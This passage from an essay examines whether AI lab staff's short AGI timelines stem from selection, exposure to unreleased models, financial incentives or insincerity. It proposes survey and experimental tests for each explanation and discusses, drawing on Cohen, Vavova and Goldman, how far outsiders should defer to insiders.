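| Among researchers elsewhere | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

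Data on what researchers believed when they entered the field would separate selection from the other causes, and honest answers about what they believe now would reveal insincerity. Exposure and self-persuasion would produce the same results on both measures. Telling them apart requires changing people's rewards but not their information, or their information but not their rewards. The figure for researchers elsewhere helps little, because distinguishing 18% from 20% would take thousands of respondents.

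The causes are probably mixed, and the same measurements can divide the gap among them. Suppose 20% of the field were believers originally, 45% of recruits were believers at entry, 55% are believers in private now, and 60% tell their employer they are. Selection then accounts for 25 points of the 40-point gap between 20% and 60%, insincerity accounts for 5, and exposure and self-persuasion share the remaining 10.

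This calculation works only if it includes everyone who joined, even those who later left. If 40 of 100 recruits were believers and 33 of the 60 doubters later resigned, believers would make up about 60% of those who stayed, even though nobody had changed their mind.

### Asking before the job offer

The most informative test would be a panel survey that asks the same people the same questions every year. It should start before anyone has a job offer, perhaps late in a doctorate, and keep following people whether or not they join a lab. If selection is the cause, future lab staff will already differ from their classmates in the first round, and the gap will stay the same. If exposure is the cause, the two groups will start out alike and move apart after one group begins work at a lab.

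Incentives would also move the groups' views apart, but perhaps sooner than exposure would. A recruit who has signed a contract has been promised shares and has told her friends where she is going, but she has not yet used an unreleased model. If her timeline shortens between signing and her first day, evidence from the job probably isn't the cause. The test isn't perfect, because she may have learned something in her interviews.

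The main difficulty is that people outside the labs see models improve too. The September repeat poll in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* suggests that their views also shift. A panel therefore has to compare recruits with similar people outside the labs. If the share of believers rose from 20% to 60% among recruits and from 20% to 35% among their classmates, the job would account for 25 points of the recruits' 40-point rise. This estimate assumes that the recruits would have reacted to public news as their classmates did.

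Hiring also changes from year to year. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions and that its managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. This change could explain a difference between people hired in 2023 and in 2026, so each year's recruits need to be measured separately when they join.

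One large lab would supply enough recruits for a panel. Anthropic's retirement plan had 273 active participants at the start of 2024 and 870 at the end, according to its filing on the Department of Labor's *Form 5500 Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025). A panel of about 600 recruits could measure the change in the share who believe in AI risk to within roughly five percentage points.

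No lab or survey team has published a panel like this. An easier substitute is to ask current staff what they believed when they joined. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for its own employees, already includes their start date and how much they used AI a year earlier. But people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make the effects of exposure look like selection. Researchers could check some of these memories against blog posts and forecasts dated before the person joined.

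### Applicants who only just got in

Someone who joins a lab might have changed her mind anyway. To allow for this, a survey team could compare applicants who narrowly got a job with those who narrowly missed one. If the lab scores candidates, those just above and just below the cut-off should have very similar abilities and beliefs.

If selection explains the disagreement, researchers who got the job and those who didn't should still agree a year later. If exposure or incentives explain it, those who got the job should have changed their views, so this test can't distinguish between exposure and incentives.

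Suppose 55% of both accepted and rejected applicants to a frontier lab were believers in AI risk when they applied, and a year later 70% of the accepted applicants and 58% of the rejected ones were. The job would seem to have added 12 percentage points. But if 30% of the rejected applicants had joined another frontier lab, where the work had the same effect, the true effect would be about 17 points. Reliably detecting a 12-point difference would take around 250 people in each group.

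Rejection might change beliefs, since a disappointed applicant may decide that the lab was deluded. A manager could also move a favoured applicant above the hiring cutoff because they share the same views. Labs presumably have the interview scores, but they have published neither the scores nor what applicants believed. Applicants asked about their beliefs would also need a promise that the lab would never see their answers.

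### Giving people access at different times

Employees start using a new model at different times. One engineer might get it in March and a similar colleague in June. If exposure shapes their views, the first engineer's views should change in the spring and the second's should catch up in the summer. Selection and incentives wouldn't produce this pattern, because the two held similar beliefs when they joined and have similar rewards.

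Anthropic has already used this kind of data to study output. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Adding a question about beliefs would be simple. If staff choose when to adopt a tool, however, enthusiasts will adopt it first, so the lab could randomize the order of access. Colleagues would still talk, which would make the measured effect too small. The test would also miss whatever staff learn from training models rather than using them.

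Surveys of ordinary users can't replace an experiment. In a survey for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic examined whether people's use of Claude shapes what they expect from AI. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, Anthropic described expectations about the pace of progress as "strikingly consistent" across groups, regardless of experience. This is mild evidence that ordinary use does not change people's timelines much. But everyone in the survey had chosen to use Claude, and chatting with a released model is much weaker exposure than working at a lab.

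Giving outsiders access at random would be a stronger test. A lab could recruit 200 academics, give a randomly chosen half an unreleased model for three months, and make the others wait. All of them would keep their university jobs and own no shares. The academics with access should move towards the insiders' views if exposure causes the disagreement, but not if selection or incentives do.

Three months of access may be too short. If exposure raises the share of believers from 20% to 60% at a steady rate over two years, it adds only 5 points in three months. Detecting that would take about 1,100 people in each group. With 100 in each, the study could detect a difference of about 18 points. Asking for a date or a probability instead of a yes or no would help, as would longer access and a chance to watch a training run.

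The volunteers' answers might also reflect gratitude or a guess about what the lab hoped to find. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) had a similar problem, as well as a problem with who took part. It compared people's risk estimates before and after a provocatively titled event at Harvard. Only some of the roughly 180 people who had chosen to attend completed the surveys, and they may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after hearing a talk about the danger. A group still waiting for access would show how much views change without it, but would not remove the pressure on those who have access. METR's visit to Anthropic came close to this experiment, but its evaluators were not chosen at random.

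### When staff can sell their shares

Anthropic's stock market listing let its staff reduce their financial interest in the company without leaving it. *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined stake of about 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. Early employees surely hold far more than recent ones.

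If owning shares leads researchers to give short timelines, those who sell most of their shares should start to give longer ones. They may also report higher risk estimates, since a safety scare would cost them less. The selection and exposure explanations predict no particular change when researchers become able to sell.

It would be better to compare staff by how much they were free to sell than by whether they sold, because people who already doubt the company's future have more reason to sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February as further dates on which blocks of shares become available for sale, with a much larger block after the annual results. If employees own part of each block, their stake can shrink in steps, and a survey could be timed around those steps.

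Those dates are the same for everyone, so other news at the time could also explain a change in views. An employee's vesting date, when she fully owns her shares, depends on when she joined. If employees' views change around their own vesting dates, a news story is unlikely to be the cause.

Once a recruit's shares have vested, she can resign without losing them, so she is freer to speak, but she still gains if the price rises. Only selling the shares removes that interest, and she still cares about her colleagues' respect after she sells. If recruits' stated views don't change after they sell, that would therefore be evidence against money as the cause, but not against status.

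Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and ended their first week at $88.30, a fall of 21%, according to MarketWatch. If staff lengthened their timelines after such falls, money could be the cause, but they might also be reasonably taking other investors' doubts into account.

The August poll of Anthropic's staff could serve as a baseline for timelines, although employees probably already expected a listing. The poll did not cover catastrophe, so a baseline for risk estimates would need a new survey, preferably before 15 December.

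### People who have left

Former staff no longer receive the salary or need their managers' approval. If they were insincere while employed, the 60% in the example should fall to about 20% soon after they leave. If they had persuaded themselves of what they said, it should fall more slowly. If selection or exposure explains their views, they should keep those views after leaving, although under exposure their timelines may gradually fall behind those of their former colleagues because they no longer see unreleased models.

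Researchers who leave a lab are not typical employees, because a change of mind about AI may have made them resign. The most useful cases are people who left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an expired visa or a partner's new job. Even they may join a rival lab or a safety non-profit, which also rewards certain beliefs.

Leaving a company does not necessarily end the financial reward either. Former employees were among those allowed to sell Anthropic shares on the first day, which means many of them still owned shares after leaving. A survey should ask leavers whether they still hold any, so that those who do can be compared with those who don't.

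The data consist mostly of scattered public statements. A survey team could find former staff through their professional profiles without a lab's permission, but getting answers would be harder. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey of AI experts in which the organisers sent personal emails to 28 people who had not replied, pressing them to respond, and three did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". A survey of former staff would need to be short and probably paid, with some money set aside for following up with people who don't reply.

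### What staff say in private

Insincerity is the easiest possibility to test. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. A random half see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any one person's answer.

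If staff are insincere, a list experiment should show far fewer believers than a direct question. The two methods should give similar results if staff are sincere, whether their beliefs come from selection, exposure or self-persuasion.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) lists four conditions that together make dishonest answers to a direct question likely. The respondent must have an audience in mind, think it could learn her answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. An employer's survey can meet all four conditions, especially when it isn't anonymous. The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the employee's name, so it would be a poor place to ask whether AGI is close.

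List experiments need large samples, because half of the respondents never see the sensitive statement and answers to the harmless statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculated that with 1,000 respondents, the bias in a direct question must exceed 16 points for the comparison to detect it reliably. In past studies the bias was typically smaller than 10 points. By their figures, about 200 staff would be enough to detect the 40-point difference in the example, but even all the staff of a large lab might be too few to detect a 5-point difference. The *svyExps methods guide* warns that respondents may also write down a plausible number instead of counting.

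A simpler experiment would survey half the staff under their own names and the other half anonymously, through a university. With 1,000 people, this could detect a difference of about 9 percentage points between the groups. It would miss people who misstate their views even when promised anonymity. No lab has published either kind of experiment on its staff's beliefs about AI.

### What staff do with their own lives

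Someone who expects AGI in five years should presumably plan for it. If researchers at the labs are insincere when they say they expect this, they should make the same plans as sceptical academics. The other explanations all predict that these researchers will act on what they say.

Retirement saving is an ambiguous measure of researchers' AI timelines, because short timelines can justify saving either less or more. Tangermann reports in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* that some researchers have stopped saving because they expect AI to destroy humanity first. A contributor to the forum discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement* notes that other people recommend saving more than usual. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone whose timeline had shortened by about 20 years was still saving for retirement but spending more freely, and had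 moved into AI work.

Some data on saving are public, but we can learn little from them. At the end of 2024, 803 of the 896 participants in Anthropic's retirement plan had money in it. Employees paid in $10.7 million that year, about $13,400 per account. But the plan appears to enrol staff automatically, and Anthropic contributed another $6.4 million, so some employees may have a balance only because they didn't opt out.

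Career plans are a better guide to what researchers believe than their stated views. A survey could ask whether they would start a project that pays off only after ten years, or take a lower salary now for a larger one in 2040. It could also offer a choice between $100 in 2030 if AI has reached a specified milestone by then and a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of paying $100 on the same date. Someone who thinks the milestone is more than 60% likely should choose the first, regardless of what her employer wants her to say. This method can measure beliefs about timelines but not about extinction, because no one would be alive to be paid.

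### Which tests to run first

The ranking below gives most weight to how much a test would reveal, and then to how easily someone could run it.

| Rank | Test | What it would tell | Feasibility | Existing data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Panel from before job offers | Most: it measures selection directly and dates any later change | Moderate, but takes years | No published panel |
| 2 | Random access for outside researchers | A lot about exposure, with no job or shares involved | Moderate, if a lab agrees | No random trial; METR's visit is the closest |
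| 3 | Staff access at different times | A lot about exposure to new models | High for a lab, low for anyone else | Output over time, but not beliefs |
| 4 | Narrowly accepted and rejected applicants | Whether the job changes views, but not why | Low without a lab's records | Scores, if labs keep them |
| 5 | Vesting and share sales | Whether money matters, but little about status | Moderate, and tied to fixed dates | Sale dates and an August baseline for timelines |
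| 6 | People who have left | Whether views outlast the rewards, for an unusual group | High | Scattered public statements |
| 7 | Anonymous methods | Only whether staff are insincere | High | None published for lab staff |
| 8 | Private choices | Sincerity, and only roughly | High for a survey, low for financial records | Company-wide saving totals |

Anonymous methods rank low because they test only one possibility, but they are cheap enough to include in all the other surveys. The panel and random access complement each other because the panel can show how much of the gap existed at entry, and random access can help explain the rest.

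Most of these tests need access to staff, models or records that labs control. A lab that expects an embarrassing result can refuse to take part, so the labs that agree may not be typical. A lab that takes part can also withhold results, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. The parties should therefore agree on the questions and on publication before anyone sees the data.

### What could start now

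A lab could begin by having an outside organisation ask each of its next group of recruits for a timeline and a risk estimate between signing and starting work, then repeat the questions every year. The lab would see only group averages. It could also record when each employee first uses a new model, and assign early access by lottery where the work allows. Anthropic has already surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of AI, and ten times as many staff answered its August poll, so the extra effort would be small.

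A university survey team could start without any lab's help by following doctoral students. If 4% of the students join frontier labs, as in the earlier example, a panel of 2,500 would eventually include about 100 recruits, enough to tell whether 20% or 60% of them were believers when they joined. The team could also give the same questionnaire to people who have already left the labs, and should record timelines and risk estimates separately.

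Before its next visit to a lab, an outside evaluator such as METR could ask both the staff who are going and those staying behind to write down dated forecasts. If more people are qualified than can go, it could choose among them at random. It could also bring a few sceptical professors, since their reactions would be better evidence of why academics disagree with insiders than the reactions of people who already work on AI risk. A visiting team is too small for precise estimates, but if several sceptics saw the private evidence and none changed their minds, the exposure explanation would look considerably weaker.

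## Should the origin of insiders' views change how far others trust them?

Nobody has yet run the tests that would separate the effects of exposure, selection and incentives, but legislators, investors and students have to decide now how far to trust people who work at frontier labs. Deferring to an expert means moving your belief towards theirs because they hold it. An outsider who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 30%, and raises it to 50% on hearing that most insiders expect it, has deferred to them. If she raises it after studying a lab's test results herself, she has responded to evidence, and her new estimate doesn't depend on what the staff think of the results.

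### The argument from origins

People who tell insiders "you only think that because you work there" usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Insiders expect AGI soon because of whom the labs hire or what the labs reward.
2. These causes would have led insiders to the same belief if AGI were far away.
3. If a group would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
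4. So outsiders should not move towards insiders' timelines merely because insiders hold them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is hard to deny. Evidence for a claim is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, whereas a belief that people would have held anyway is equally likely in both cases. The dispute is about the first two premises, which are factual claims that may be true of some insiders but not others. Both are false if the exposure explanation is correct.

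Philosophers have mostly discussed a harder question, whether the believer herself should lose confidence. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000) imagined identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. Then each realises that she would almost certainly have her sister's faith if they had swapped homes. Cohen thought this realisation should make it harder for both to keep their convictions.

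In 1961, Cohen chose to do his graduate work in philosophy at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) recounts that it disturbed Cohen that he seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

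Cohen turned this worry into an argument that many political, religious and philosophical beliefs are irrational. On this argument, it is irrational to hold a view over a rival one if you know you have no good reason to prefer it, and you have no good reason unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than your rivals'. Many people, when pressed, would admit that upbringing rather than better grounds explains why they disagree with their rivals. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, because it condemns so many thoughtful people, but he found it hard to say which step was wrong. Boot calls the argument fallacious in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay that borrows Cohen's title.

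The argument does not undermine every belief that people owe to their upbringing. Someone raised to think the earth is round can admit that flat-earth parents would have taught her otherwise and still keep her belief, because she can show that her grounds are better. An engineer at a lab is in the same position if she has seen data that professors have not. Her choice of employer then explains her belief only because it gave her access to that data.

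An insider needs to do more than say that the case for short timelines is much stronger than outsiders realise. Cohen considered the reply that people hear the deepest version of the case for their own community's view, and answered that members of the rival community do too. Engineers know the subtle defences of scaling, just as roboticists know the subtle reasons why machines fail at simple tasks.

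### Causes, grounds and error

The usual reply to arguments of this kind is that the cause of a belief does not settle whether it is true. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with an example. He believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is both the cause of his belief and his reason for holding it. Similarly, "she expects AGI soon because she works at a lab" might mean that the lab pays her to believe it or that it showed her why AGI soon is likely.

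A belief with a bad cause can still be true. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and thought that a person with good evidence can count herself lucky that her upbringing led her to believe what that evidence supports. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore obvious signs of error. If someone learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

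To illustrate her own view, Vavova imagines an experiment in which participants watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. One participant leaves convinced that pets help. She then learns that half of the participants were shown hidden cues in the video, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. There is a 50% chance she was in that half, so she should lose confidence. She can't reassure herself by reasoning that she must have read the data correctly because pets do help.

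Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. An insider therefore can't use her belief that AGI is close as evidence that working at a lab improved her judgement. She could point to METR's measurements or to a record of accurate forecasts. If she learned that colleagues with more shares had shorter timelines than equally informed colleagues with fewer, she would have an independent reason to doubt her own timeline.

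Vavova's principle requires her to revise a belief only when she has some positive reason to suspect an error, so she doesn't have to prove that her judgement is sound before she may believe anything. According to Vavova, White worried that demanding such proof would lead to doubt about almost everything.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, gives insiders another defence. She argues that people can sometimes rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, because there is more than one reasonable way to weigh it. Suppose a woman believes in God and learns that she would have become an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere. If both ways of weighing the evidence are rational, her community did not make her irrational, and she can keep her belief. Schoenfield contrasts her with a student who should distrust her answer to a logic problem because she may have taken a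 drug that makes people bad at logic.

More than one conclusion about timelines may well be rational. One researcher might give most weight to 15 years of steady improvement, and another to 60 years of failed predictions about AI. But this defence doesn't cover researchers who violate their own standards of reasoning. As Vavova reports, Schoenfield thinks even Cohen may have had cause to worry that he had done so. An insider who would reject a straight line drawn through five data points in any other field, but accepts one that predicts AGI, has the same cause to worry.

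Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes in-between "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but does not justify giving it up. He argues that the believer then has a practical reason to do something about the worry. An insider might, for example, go through her evidence with a sceptical professor.

Insiders can be justified in keeping their views without giving outsiders enough reason to defer to them. If two ways of weighing the evidence are equally rational and a lab has gathered people who favor one of them, those people can all reasonably keep their timelines. But an outsider who weighs the evidence differently has no reason to switch.

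### 85 believers and 15 doubters

Suppose a lab hires 100 people, of whom 85 believe AGI will arrive within ten years and 15 doubt it. The lab would hire the same mix whether or not the believers are right. Over the next two years, each doubter has a 40% chance of becoming a believer if the believers are right, and a 10% chance if they are wrong. The believers never change their minds. On average, 6 doubters convert if the believers are right, which brings the share of believers to 91%, and 1.5 convert if they are wrong, which brings it to 86.5%.

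An outsider who talks to one employee at random will probably meet a believer whether or not the claim is true. Meeting one favours the claim by 91 to 86.5, or about 1.05 to 1, which should raise her confidence in it from 50% to just over 51%. The share of believers in the whole lab helps her only if she knows what the share was at the start. If the lab had hired 90 believers and 10 doubters, the final share would average 91% even if the claim were false. These numbers are invented, and they match the 91% in the poll of Anthropic's staff only by coincidence, but that poll result is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting share.

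The doubters are much more informative. A conversion is four times as likely if the claim is true, so learning that one randomly chosen doubter has converted should move the outsider from 50% to 80%. A doubter who has not converted is evidence against the claim, by 90 to 60, or 3 to 2. If the 15 doubters make up their minds independently and k of them convert, the outsider should multiply her odds by:

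**4^k × (2/3)^(15 − k)**

| Doubters who convert, out of 15 | What this favours | Chance that the claim is true, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The claim is false, by 73 to 1 | 1% |
| 3 | The claim is false, by 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 4 | The claim is true, by 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 6 | The claim is true, by 107 to 1 | 99% |

A lab could publicise three sceptics who changed their minds, but if another 12 did not, the 15 cases together are evidence against the claim. Famous converts are therefore a poor guide unless outsiders also know how many people saw the same things and did not change their minds.

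The odds in the table are so large because the doubters do not influence one another. Suppose instead that 14 of the 15 doubters copy the other one, a respected colleague who has a 40% chance of converting if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The average final shares are still 91% if the claim is true and 86.5% if it is false. But if all 15 convert, this favours the claim by only 4 to 1, the same as one independent conversion, whereas 15 independent conversions would favour it by more than a billion to one.

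### When another expert's agreement counts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone who can't judge a subject for herself should choose between experts who disagree, as insiders and academics do. He points out that it doesn't help her to be told, as some philosophers hold, that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to.

It is tempting to side with the larger group, but Goldman shows why that can be a mistake. Suppose one expert, X, believes a claim, and a second expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by:

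**P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)**

If Y slavishly follows X, both probabilities are 100% and her agreement adds nothing. Her agreement also adds nothing if she agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, because the ratio is still 1. Goldman calls her a "non-discriminating reflector". If she agrees 80% of the time when X is right and 40% when X is wrong, the ratio is 2. If X and Y were two of the lab's converts, their conversions would then together favour the claim by 8 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 if they were independent.

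Y's opinion adds evidence if she might have noticed that X was wrong. She could have made her own observations, or looked for objections to X's reasons and found that the objections failed. So colleagues who all saw the same demonstration can still add evidence to one another's opinions, provided they tried to explain it away. But if the demonstration was misleading, it may have misled them all.

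Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often learned from the same person. Shared sources must be even more common among people who share an employer, internal reports and unreleased models. A small group of independent, reliable experts can therefore deserve more weight than a large group whose views depend on one another's. Goldman would not advise a non-expert to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

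The number of experts who hold a view matters less for some decisions than for others. 80,000 Hours compares AI to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't, and argues that people should act as if the risk is significant. If the 30% all heard this from one mechanic, their number exaggerates the evidence, but a good mechanic's warning would be enough on its own to delay the flight.

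### What each explanation means for deference

If exposure explains insiders' views, outsiders should defer to them, but only about the kinds of things they have seen. An engineer who has used an unreleased model for three months knows much better what it can do than a professor who hasn't, but her opinion about whether people could control far stronger systems deserves little extra weight. Even on subjects insiders know firsthand, an outsider who has read the published evidence shouldn't count it twice by also deferring to insiders who relied on it. Insiders also see new models only a short time before outsiders do, so this reason to defer to them soon expires.

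Goldman describes another reason to trust insiders more on short-range questions. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Non-experts can learn whom to trust by seeing whether such predictions come true, which they can do for claims about next year's models but not for predictions of human extinction.

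Selection calls for a different adjustment. If selection fully explains insiders' views, working at a lab did not cause any employee's belief, so it is wrong to tell one of them "you only think that because you work there." But outsiders still should not be impressed by how many employees agree. The share of believers among everyone the lab might have hired is more relevant, with extra weight given to those who had studied the subject most closely.

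Selection doesn't make the employees' arguments any worse. A calculation of how much computation a lab can buy by 2030 is right or wrong whoever made it. An outsider who can't follow the technical details can still look for what Goldman calls "dialectical superiority". If one side answers every objection and the other leaves the main ones unanswered, that is some evidence that the first side has more expertise, though a polished speaker can create the same impression. The number of arguments on each side is less reliable evidence. If 85 people look for reasons to expect AGI soon and 15 look for reasons to doubt it, the 85 will probably produce a longer list whatever the truth is.

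Incentives reduce the weight of the opinions they reward. Suppose that in the lab of 100 people, shares and status would persuade 30% of the doubters whether or not the claim was true, and the evidence could still persuade some of the rest. Then 58% of doubters would convert if the claim were true and 37% if it were false, so each conversion would favour the claim by only 1.6 to 1. Each doubter who held out would still count against it by 3 to 2.

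Goldman's example of biased expertise is a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies funded by non-profits, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias is an obvious explanation, but there may also have been selection, with companies choosing to fund studies of the drugs that looked most promising.

A statement that goes against the speaker's interests can be stronger evidence than the same statement from a neutral person. People rarely say things that could cost them money unless they believe them, which is why American courts accept some second-hand statements of this kind. Suppose an engineer with nothing at stake would call 80% of unsafe models unsafe, and 20% of safe ones. Either verdict is then four times as likely when it is true as when it is false. Now suppose she owns shares that fall when a release slips,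 and this stops her from giving half of her correct warnings and three-quarters of her false ones. She now warns about 40% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. Her warning is eight times as likely when the model is unsafe as when it is safe, but her reassurance is only about 1.6 times as likely when the model is safe as when it is unsafe.

The warning gains weight only because the financial pressure suppresses weak worries more often than strong ones. If it suppressed half of each, her warning would still be worth 4 to 1. Listeners also need to know which claims would serve the speaker's interests. A capabilities researcher speaks against her interests when she says progress has slowed, and a safety researcher whose grants depend on AI seeming dangerous does so when she says a risk is smaller than she had thought. A chief executive's warning may also serve the company, so it deserves less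 extra weight.

### The same discounts for academics

Academics also deserve deference on what they have seen, such as how robots fail at simple tasks, but they may not have studied how fast AI as a whole is improving. 80,000 Hours points out that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish AI papers without being good at judging broad trends. An outsider who defers to "most AI professors" about AI in 2035 may be relying on expertise that few of them have.

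A department could also hire 85 doubters and 15 believers whether or not AGI was near. The final share of doubters would then be as weak as evidence about AGI as the share of believers at the lab. The useful evidence would come from believers who worked closely with the models, both those who became doubters and those who kept believing.

Professors aren't independent of one another either. They learned from the same supervisors and review one another's papers, and Cohen's example itself came from universities. Vavova imagines a version of it in which Harvard's leading philosopher was charismatic and Oxford's was a bore. Cohen could then have trusted his Oxford training more, because students there would have been less likely to be swayed by their teacher's charm. An outsider who compares a lab with a computer science department could similarly ask where a junior researcher can more easily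 disagree with the people in charge. The answer may vary more between teams than between the two kinds of institution.

Goldman warns that interests can also bias a whole discipline. Researchers who compete with a neighbouring field for money and recognition may exaggerate their evidence or judge it too leniently, and outsiders will find this hard to detect. A professor who has spent 20 years on a rival method therefore deserves less weight when he says large models are about to reach their limits, and more when he says they have made his method obsolete. A professor who warns of extinction also speaks against his interests if his academic colleagues look down on such talk, unless the warning brings him grants or fame from elsewhere.

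### Is explaining a belief too easy?

The writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the habit of explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father correctly argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man.

Much of the argument about AI insiders deserves criticism for focusing on people's motives instead of their claims. Anyone can find a motive for an opponent's view in a few seconds, whereas checking a forecast of computing power may take a week. Both sides can also keep attributing motives to each other indefinitely without saying anything about AI.

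The objection is strongest against people who could assess the arguments themselves. A machine learning professor who can read the scaling papers has little excuse for judging them by their authors' financial interests instead of their arguments. Most legislators can't assess the papers, and the experts' interests and independence may be among the few things they can judge. Goldman includes interests among five sources of evidence for non-experts for this reason, along with the experts' arguments, other experts' agreement, assessments of their expertise, and their track records.

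Even then, the origin of an opinion can be a reason to give it no weight, but it can't show that the opposite is true. Suppose the outsider who raised her estimate from 30% to 50% on hearing what insiders think then learns that hiring fully explains their agreement. She should go back to 30%, but no lower. People who say that insiders expect AGI soon because of money, and conclude that AGI is far away, make this mistake.

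An outsider should also have some evidence that the suspected cause is at work. Vavova similarly argues that believers should worry about an error when it is probable, not merely possible. Owning shares could always have distorted an engineer's timeline. Such distortion would become probable if timelines grew longer after staff sold their shares, but no one has yet measured this.

Suspicion about motives can stop people from looking for information. AI Impacts suggested that if bias does not explain why AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ, one group probably knows something the other doesn't, and it would be worth finding out what. An outsider who suspects insiders of bias can still ask them what they have seen that would change a professor's mind, and ask the professor what would change the insiders' minds.
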